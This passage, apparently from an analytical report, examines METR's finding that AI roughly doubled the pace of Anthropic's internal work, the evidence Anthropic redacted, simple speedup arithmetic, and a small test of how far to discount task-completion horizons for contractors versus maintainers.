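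METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what kind of evidence was missing, and it says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to take the conclusion partly on trust.

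METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones. If agents needed people with deep knowledge of Anthropic's systems to direct them and check their work, a shortage of those people's time would be a bottleneck. We can't tell from the public version whether METR looked for it.

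A twofold acceleration is also compatible with agents that are still poor at high-context work. Suppose AI does a share s of the work in no time, and people do the rest as fast as before. The whole job then goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast, so AI needs to take over only half of the work to double the speed. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it sped up the work by a factor of about 1.8, which requires a share of 44%. The agents could be doing only the parts that anyone with clear instructions could do, while the staff did everything that depended on knowing the company's plans. Real research isn't so easily divided, and limited computing power slows it down too, but the calculation shows that a company-wide speedup is weak evidence about any particular kind of work.

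Anthropic's own account suggests a roughly similar division. Anthropic says that Claude can work out a method for an underspecified engineering problem, while people still supply the goal, and that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. Choosing goals takes some of what a maintainer knows, but at Anthropic it also involves scientific judgement that can't be gained by reading the code.

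The company also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR but was giving his own view, argued from this that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. His assumption about the code is a serious weakness, because developers in the 2025 trial wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour with AI and still took longer than without it.

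Claims of still larger gains need a clear definition of what has grown. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as one where Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI if its staff could work four hours for every hour they work now, counting meetings, planning and everything else an insider does. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself put the acceleration just under twofold in the private version of its August risk report, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

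### Discounted, undiscounted or neither?

The 18 issues in METR's *Research Update* come with maintainers' times, so they allow a small test of how far to discount a horizon. The table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's predicted success rate on a job that takes a maintainer 78 minutes, the average for those issues. The predictions use a horizon of one hour, a slope of 1 and the models of the gap from earlier in the report.

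| Assumption about contractors | Contractor's time | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Same time as a maintainer (no discount) | 78 minutes | 43% |
| 80 extra minutes | 2.6 hours | 28% |
| 70 extra minutes, plus 1.13 per maintainer minute | 3.9 hours | 20% |
| 5 times as long | 6.5 hours | 13% |
| 12 times as long | 15.6 hours | 6% |

The agent passed the tests in 38% of runs, with an interval from 19% to 57%. This result is consistent with no discount or with a fixed startup time, and barely consistent with a growing one, but it rules out a constant ratio of 5 or more. METR took it as evidence that getting the core function right on these issues is no harder than completing hour-long tasks in its suite.

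The ranking reverses when the standard is readiness to merge. Fifteen failures in a row would be very unlikely if the true success rate were 43%, but would happen about one time in eight at 13% and four times in ten at 6%. The agreement in the numbers is probably a coincidence, not evidence that a maintainer's standards bring back the full discount. The agent failed mostly on tests, documentation and formatting, whereas the contractors lost their time learning an unfamiliar codebase.

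The test is also weak because it uses one old model and 18 issues, which METR chose because their authors had written tests for them. These issues are probably clearer than average. A maintainer also spent much of the 78 minutes on documentation and tests, which the automatic score doesn't count, so the core function alone may have taken considerably less time.

The trials of people using AI can't settle the choice between discounts at all, because speedup and unaided success are different quantities. Suppose a maintainer hands a job to an agent, spends r minutes explaining it and checking the result, and does the job by hand in m minutes if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average total time is

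T = r + (1 − p) × m

and the agent saves time only if r is less than p × m. For a two-hour job, the 19% increase in the 2025 trial corresponds to a total of 143 minutes. An agent that succeeded a fifth of the time would produce that total if r were 47 minutes. (The developers in the trial mostly worked alongside the AI rather than handing over whole jobs, so this is only an illustration.)

Suppose a much better agent succeeds 95% of the time, and r stays at 47 minutes. The total falls to 53 minutes, a speedup of about 2.3 times. A longer horizon would then raise p by at most five points and save at most six more minutes. The maintainer would gain much more from an agent that needed less explanation or wrote code that was quicker to check. METR labelled its recordings from the 2025 trial to separate the time developers spent prompting, waiting and reviewing. Labelling recordings of current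 tools in the same way would show how large r still is for people who know the code.
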